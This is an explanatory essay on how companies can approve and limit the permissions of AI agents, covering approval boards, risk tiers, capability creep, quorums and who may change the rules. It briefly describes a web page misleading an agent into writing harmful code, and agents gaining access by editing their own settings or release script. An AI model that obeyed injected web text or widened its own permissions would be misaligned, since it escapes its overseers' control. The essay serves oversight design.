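DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* surveyed almost 1,000 people in software and related jobs. It sorted them into four performance groups, from low to elite, based on how often they released software, how long a change took to reach users, how quickly they recovered from incidents, and what share of changes caused problems. Respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be in the low group if significant changes needed approval from an outside board or a senior manager. The report found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer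 failed changes. Respondents with a clear approval process, whatever it was, were 1.8 times more likely to be in the elite group.

The direct evidence for peer review is older. According to DORA's *2014 State of DevOps Report*, performance fell when teams needed outside approval to release software and rose when they reviewed one another's code. Outside approval barely reduced failed changes.

These surveys can't establish that boards cause poor performance. The 2019 survey collected answers at a single point in time from people recruited through mailing lists, social media and personal contacts. DORA observes that companies often add approvals after releases go wrong, so bad releases may lead to boards as well as result from them. Because faster companies score better on two of the four measures, a board that met once a month would push a company toward the low group even if the board caught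 every bad change.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority studied more than a million changes at financial firms. Review boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected none in 2019, according to the passage quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*. The boards may still have been useful, because teams may fix or drop weak proposals before the meeting. The regulator also found that firms with longer-established governance tended to have more successful changes, as Regulation Tomorrow reports.

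A defender of committees could reply that permissions for agents differ from software changes. Reviewers can read the code in a release, but they can't read actions an agent hasn't yet chosen. A failed release usually causes visible trouble and can be rolled back, whereas a bad grant may go unnoticed for months and any leaked data can't be taken back. DORA's failure measure counts changes that degrade a service, so it would miss a leak that didn't. Also, only 1% of the 2019 respondents worked in information security.

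A count of failures also doesn't show how serious they are. In the British data, changes caused 7.4% of the incidents that affected customers but 24% of those that firms classed as high severity, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change*.

This reply is a good reason to review some grants more strictly than releases, but a weaker reason to have a committee do it. DORA's survey supported the idea that slow approval leads teams to save up changes and release them in larger, riskier batches. Slow approval could also lead teams to request more access than they need. If every request takes a month, a team that needs access to six websites might ask for access to the whole internet to avoid having to make another request.

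DORA's *Streamlining change approval* suggests keeping boards but having them improve the approval process and decide major business trade-offs, while peers and automated tests check individual changes. It also recommends extra scrutiny for high-risk changes. A committee could similarly write the rules for agent permissions and decide the few grants that put the whole company at risk, leaving the rest to people who know the systems.

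### Sorting requests by the harm they could do

A company still has to decide which requests need the stricter review. It can base that decision on whether it could undo the worst likely result and how far the damage would spread. Both are easier to judge than an agent's general trustworthiness. A good record with narrow access doesn't show how an agent will handle wider access, so a high trust rating isn't enough reason to approve a request quickly.

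The right approver can differ for two agents that run on the same model. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) puts an agent that makes irreversible payments with little review in a different risk tier from one that drafts internal memos. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) turns the idea into fixed rules for agents that run cloud software. An agent may read without approval, even in production. It may make changes freely in development but needs approval to make them in production, and it can't delete anything in production.

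Suppose an agent has completed 300 tasks without a failure. Its failure rate could still be as high as 1%. If a failure costs $500 to fix, the expected loss is at most $5 per task, but if a failure leaks data worth $5 million, the expected loss could reach $50,000. Ten times as many tasks without a failure would reduce both figures tenfold, but the second would still be 10,000 times the first.

Read access can be as risky as write access. In an example from Barrett and colleagues, read access to sensitive data is a medium or high risk, while write access is a medium risk. Nobody in the example gets permanent access to highly sensitive data.

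Evidence about the agent still matters. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on trust and authorization, proposes allowing an action only if its risk is below the system's current level of trust. A company could choose approvers based on the change's reversibility and reach, then let them decide based on the agent's record. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* argues that monitoring and rollback can't be enough when harm is both irreversible and too large to tolerate. In that case, the company has to withhold the permission or send the action through a separate process that doesn't use an agent.

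### When small grants add up

A serious weakness of sorting requests one at a time is that small grants can add up to a large one, as with the software team's three requests. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls a related problem capability creep, in which an agent gains more access through a series of steps that are each authorized. Checks that look at each call separately can't detect it.

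Existing tools offer little help. Surapani and colleagues compared ten families of security mechanisms against seven requirements. No family more than partially met the requirement to limit how much information an agent can accumulate beyond what its task needs. Their review covered 89 sources, so it may have missed unpublished systems.

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes checking combinations across agents before anything goes wrong. The method links two agents if one can write something the other reads, or if they can communicate directly, and if the resources they can reach are far enough apart. The distance between two resources is

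d = F × 2^−(2D + 1),

where D is the depth of the smallest organizational unit that contains both, and F runs from 1 to 2 depending on how sensitive they are. If two systems have only the whole company in common, D is 0 and the distance is between 0.5 and 1. If they belong to the same department, D is 1 and the distance is between 0.125 and 0.25. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore flag connections between departments but miss two highly sensitive systems inside one. Parisel demonstrates the method on an invented company, and a link shows only that influence is possible.

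A simpler safeguard is to sort each request by everything the agent could do afterward, rather than by what the request adds. Adding one documentation site is a small change for an agent that only reads code, but the request should go to the deployment approvers if the agent can also write and release code. Tomašev and colleagues suggest writing permission rules as code so that software can check the combined effect of many grants. A company could also require a full review after, say, every five small grants, in case the automatic check misses something.

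### The three requests in one procedure

The software team's requests could all follow the same steps:

1. The requester states the need, the access the agent would gain and the narrowest alternative. Zhou and Zhang suggest first authorizing limited exploration, so that the agent can look for a plan that needs no wider grant.
2. Software adds the agent's existing permissions and uses the total to choose the approvers.
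3. The approvers vote before seeing one another's votes. Any rejection stops the request.
4. The wait begins. When it ends, the system confirms that the model, the tools and the request haven't changed.
5. The grant starts, and an auditor who didn't approve it checks how the agent uses it.

The settings below are an example of how a company might do this, not a standard. Dana owns the repository, Priya works in security, Tom runs the live service and Lena runs the build systems. Noor, who runs customer support, joins them for the deployment decision.

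| Setting | Write access | Internet access | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | A separate branch, excluding the release script and the agent's own settings, because changing either could give it more access | Six documentation sites and one package registry, because the work needs no others | Only versions that a person has reviewed, because a web page could mislead the agent into writing harmful code |
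| Approvers | Dana, because she answers for the code. A developer makes the request | Priya, Tom and Lena, because a leak or a bad package could affect all their systems. Dana makes the request | Tom, Priya and Noor, because they understand different risks and Noor gains nothing from a quick release. Dana makes the request |
| Quorum | One, because the team can delete a bad branch | Two of three, because a leak is permanent but one absence shouldn't block the work | All three, because each knows something the others don't. Deputies cover absences |
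| Wait | None, because mistakes are easy to undo | 24 hours, because others may know of secrets in the code | 48 hours on working days, because support staff need time to object |
| Expiry | 180 days, because the need changes slowly | 90 days, because the list of useful sites changes | 30 days, because about eight releases give the approvers new evidence |
| Audit | A monthly sample of changes, because people already review code before merging it | A weekly check of network logs, because blocked attempts may reveal a problem early | Every release, because there are few and customers bear the harm |

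All three grants also end if the supplier changes the model.

The scope matters more than the number of approvers. If write access included the release script, the agent could once again deploy. Because a person must review each version, an instruction on a web page cannot reach customers unchecked.

### Ten people or thousands of agents

A ten-person company probably has no security department, and Dana may own both the repository and the live service. The company could still require one colleague's approval for write access. For internet access, it could require one approval from somebody other than the requester, then tell all ten people and wait 24 hours before granting it. The notice and the wait provide some of the benefit of a second approver, provided people read the message.

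For deployment, two colleagues and an outside adviser could form the quorum. If the company can't find three suitable people, it should keep approving each release separately instead of giving the agent standing permission. The company can also keep the paperwork short. For a single agent with fixed tools and no sub-agents, Surapani and colleagues consider a verified identity and enforcement outside the model essential, and detailed delegation rules less urgent.

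A firm with 5,000 agents has the opposite problem. If each agent has four permissions that come up for renewal every 90 days, the firm has about 80,000 renewals a year. If two approvers each spend ten minutes on every renewal, the reviews take nearly 27,000 hours a year, or the full-time work of about 16 people. They would soon approve requests without reading them.

*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) points out that institutions already delegate authority by approving rules instead of every action. A firm could approve a rule letting any agent without access to customer data read a fixed list of documentation sites. The system would grant matching requests automatically and end permissions that agents don't use. If such rules covered 95% of renewals, people would have 4,000 left to review, or about 1,300 hours of work. System owners could handle most of those, as at Microsoft.

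The firm should also limit how many requests each approver receives in a day and let the excess wait or expire. Otherwise, if a faulty agent files hundreds of requests, an approver could miss a dangerous one among them.

A rule that automatically grants permissions to thousands of agents should get the strictest approval the firm has, because one careless word could give all of them access they don't need. Somebody should also check a random sample of the automatic grants, because a request may match the rule's wording but not its purpose.

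### Who may change the procedure?

The procedure depends on editable settings, such as the list of approvers, the quorums, the delays and the rules for sorting requests. Barrett and colleagues warn that an organization's authorization policy may become one of its most security-sensitive configurations.

Suppose the largest grant needs q approvals, but r people can change the procedure. If r is smaller than q, those r people can lower the requirement to r and then approve the grant themselves. The real quorum is therefore

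min(q, r).

The same people could also remove the waiting period. A change to the procedure must therefore require at least as many approvals, and at least as long a wait, as the largest grant the procedure governs.

Requiring a minimum number of approvers isn't enough if the wrong people can count toward it. If any three managers could change the procedure, they might replace Priya, Tom and Noor with people who never refuse. Changes to the procedure should therefore need the consent of the same approvers as the largest grant. Those three could still lower their own threshold, like the AWS team described earlier. Also requiring the consent of a fourth person who doesn't approve grants, such as a company director, makes that harder.

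At Microsoft, an approved change to an access policy takes effect in under 30 seconds, which is convenient for routine edits but leaves no time to object to a bad one. A team might also try to loosen a rule because it blocks a pending request. Parisel wants the security policy's owner to set the risk threshold independently of the permissions agents currently have, and to record the reasons. A company could also apply new rules only to requests made after the rules take effect.

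No agent should vote on the procedure or be able to edit it. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system that runs scientific work with coding agents and applies a milder rule. Agents can edit a user's project files without asking, but in the normal setup they need approval to write to their own configuration, because that could change their permissions.

In Dana's company, a change to the procedure could need approval from Tom, Priya, Noor and a director, followed by 72 hours' notice to all staff. Changing that requirement would need the same four approvals, because otherwise the other three could remove the director as an approver and then rewrite everything else.
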